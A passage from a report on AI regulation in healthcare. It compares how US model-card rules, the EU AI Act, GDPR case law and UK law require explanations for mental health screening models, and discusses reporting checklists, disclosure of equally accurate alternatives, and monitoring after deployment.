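The ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination law. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* adds that the ONC saw no demonstrated clinical benefit. The government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all the changes and does not show the cost of the model cards separately. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of electronic health record systems, welcomed several parts of the rule but did not mention model cards.

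Most people who commented on the proposal opposed abolishing the cards. Some argued that it hardly mattered if clinicians ignored them, because the main readers were the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety. A hospital could use the card to question a developer before buying a tool, and later to check whether the tool performed as promised. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* describes the card requirement as one of the few federal transparency rules for healthcare AI.

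The opponents have the better argument about who needed the cards, though neither side offers evidence that the cards changed what hospitals bought or how patients fared. The ONC's point about the FDA is weak for questionnaire models because many will be exempt from FDA review. Nonalgorithmic goes slightly too far in saying that the information will now exist only where a hospital demands it by contract, because a developer who relies on the FDA exemption must still disclose inputs, training data and test results to meet the fourth condition. But that disclosure need not cover who paid for the tool or how the developer will maintain it, and no certifier checks it.

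The anti-discrimination rule will also be harder to follow without the cards. It requires health services to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. From 28 December, a hospital buying a model will have to ask whether it relies on race, as one version of the psychosis model by Marafino and colleagues did.

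### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These will usually include screening software that informs diagnosis, because EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess most such software, and the AI Act classes AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk. Three of the Act's articles concern explanation.

| Article | Who benefits | What the law requires |
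|---|---|---|
| 13 | The clinic that uses the system | A system transparent enough for staff to interpret its output, with instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, ways to explain its output |
| 14 | The staff who oversee it | A design that lets them understand its limits, guard against over-reliance, and ignore or override its output |
| 86 | The person affected by a decision | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

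Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires that clinics be able to interpret a system's results, but it does not specify how. A points score clearly meets this requirement, and a complex model with a SHAP chart might too. A developer could also argue that a well-tested model with good instructions needs no chart, because the duty to describe explanation features applies only "where applicable".

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only for AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes AI used in hiring, education and credit. Medical devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient whose GP uses an ordinary screening device does not have this right.

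Some mental health software could still fall under Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and systems that triage emergency patients. If a public insurer used a depression score to decide who qualified for funded therapy, a person it refused could ask for an explanation. A voice screener might also be covered, because Annex III includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, but it is unclear whether a model that estimates the probability of a disorder is inferring an emotion.

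Most of these duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply to them generally do not have to comply until their design changes significantly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes a new mechanism for easing the rules in particular sectors, so the duties on medical software may change again.

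It is less clear when Article 86 will take effect. It is not among the high-risk duties in the Act's third chapter, and its general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies. But it covers only systems classed as high-risk under Annex III, and that classification does not take effect until December 2027. Until then, patients can rely more safely on data protection law.

### The right to information about automated decisions

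The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, mainly those made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this right requires (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she might not be able to pay.

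The court ruled that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the company could tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

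The court's suggestion differs from a list of SHAP values. In the invented model used earlier, a patient with insomnia and financial strain has an estimated risk of 0.55. The estimate would be 0.30 without the insomnia and 0.35 without the strain. If the cut-off is 0.40, a clinic could truthfully tell her either that she would have screened negative had she slept well or that she would have done so without money problems. Giving her only one of these statements would leave out half of the reason. She could not tell from the SHAP values, 0.20 and 0.15, that either change alone would have been enough for a negative result.

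Many screened patients fall outside this right because a clinician decides what happens next. However, the court held in an earlier credit case, SCHUFA (C-634/21), that a score can count as an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A clinic that interviewed everyone above the cut-off and no one below it might meet that test. Patients who scored below the cut-off and whose records no one looked at would have the strongest claim, if missing an interview counts as a significant effect. They are also the least likely to ask for an explanation, since they may not know that the software assessed them.

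### The United Kingdom

In February 2025 the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published guidance on digital mental health technology. The agency asks developers to define exactly what a product is for, who will use it and how. The product is a medical device if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a condition, and the software does enough to serve that purpose. An app that displays general advice about low mood is unlikely to count as a device, while one that calculates a person's risk of depression probably will. The guidance sets out which rules apply to developers, but does not give patients a right to the reasons for a result.

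The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, has separate evidence standards for digital health products. These are mainly about whether a product works and is worth its cost. A screening model could meet them even if patients receive no explanation of its estimates.

A patient who wants an explanation has to rely on UK data protection law, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended. When an organisation makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. UK courts may consider the ruling in C-203/22 but do not have to follow it. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, joint guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, goes further but is not binding. It advises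 organisations to explain both how they designed and tested a system and why it produced a particular result.

### Equally accurate models and the duty to disclose

None of these rules requires a developer to tell clinicians or patients that another model was equally accurate but produced different explanations. The FDA's fourth condition, the US model cards and Article 13 all concern the product the developer supplies. C-203/22 concerns the procedure "actually applied", so it also excludes models the service could have used but did not.

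The man in the earlier example has debts and plenty of friends. His clinic uses model B, which flags only people who are lonely, so he gets no interview. If data protection law applied, the clinic could tell him that he would have been offered one if he had reported loneliness. This explanation would be true, easy to understand and probably lawful, but he would not learn that model A, which is just as accurate, would have flagged him because of his debts.

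The AI Act comes closest to filling this gap. Developers of high-risk systems must keep technical documents that record their key design choices, the reasons for them and any trade-offs they made to comply with the Act. A developer who compared several models might describe the comparison there. But the Act does not require developers to search for equally accurate alternatives, and the documents are for regulators and assessors, not for clinicians or patients.

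### Survey models used for policy

The rules on explanation also largely do not apply to the models in the previous section. A model that estimates how depression varies with age or region does not diagnose or treat anyone, so it is not a medical device. If it only helps an authority decide how many therapists each district needs, it is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, because the relevant entry concerns individuals' eligibility for public benefits and services. Data protection law covers the collection of the survey answers, but the right to an explanation applies to decisions about a person, and these models are not used to make such decisions.

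An authority can go from planning services to making decisions about individuals without changing the model. For example, it might first use the model to choose districts for a new service, then use it to score residents' records and decide who may have free therapy. The second use involves individual decisions about healthcare, so both the AI Act and data protection law could apply. If the authority used the scores only to send people a letter offering an assessment, the effect on each person would probably be too small to trigger the right to an explanation.

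UK policy goes a little further than the law. The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments and some other national bodies to publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. It could cover a model that helps decide where mental health funding goes, even if it never scores an individual. Local councils can publish records voluntarily. Residents could at least learn from a published record that the model exists.

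### Reporting, disclosure and monitoring

Better reporting is the easiest remedy. In 2024 Collins and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models. Under the checklist, researchers should report how they defined the outcome, handled missing data, built the model and measured its accuracy, including its calibration. Those who artificially balanced their training data should also explain why and say whether they then recalibrated the model. That item applies to the US survey model by Salimi and colleagues, which was badly calibrated after training on an artificially balanced sample.

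The checklist would also make it easier to detect faults such as labels calculated from the inputs. But it covers only what researchers report, so a study of a badly calibrated model can satisfy every item if it describes the model honestly. Journals can require the checklist, but a company that never publishes a study can ignore it. The checklist also doesn't require researchers to report the explanations given by equally accurate models.

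A short disclosure about the choice of model would address that gap. For model B, the developer could state that another model, also 79% accurate, uses financial strain instead of loneliness, and that switching to it would change the result for 100 of every 1,000 people. This information belongs in the documents a hospital reads before buying, because a clinician seeing one patient can do little with it except ask about both loneliness and financial strain.

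A legal duty to disclose would be hard to write because regulators would have to define "equally accurate" and decide how thoroughly developers must search for alternatives. Rudin's weaker rule, that developers report how well interpretable models do on the same task, is easier to enforce. Hospitals can act without a law. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 facts from the model cards into their contracts and ask for them again whenever the developer updates the model. They could add a comparison with an interpretable model, although a small clinic may lack the bargaining power to get it.

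Monitoring after deployment can reveal faults that reports and explanations don't show in advance, such as those caused by the change in how British GPs recorded low mood. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use. In the United States, HTI-5 ends the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools in record systems, which leaves much of the monitoring to hospitals.

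One simple method is to record how often staff overrule the software. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot that used AI to review requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. They therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The public knows this only because the government kept records and a lawsuit forced their release.

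A record of overrides works less well for screening, because it contains only cases that a clinician reviewed. To count missed cases, a service has to interview some of the people the model did not flag. In the practice of 1,000 patients, 15 of the 780 people who screened negative on the PHQ-9 had depression, or about 2%. A service would need to interview roughly 500 such people to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled to 4%. That is too many for one practice, but dozens of practices using the same model in a region could share the work.
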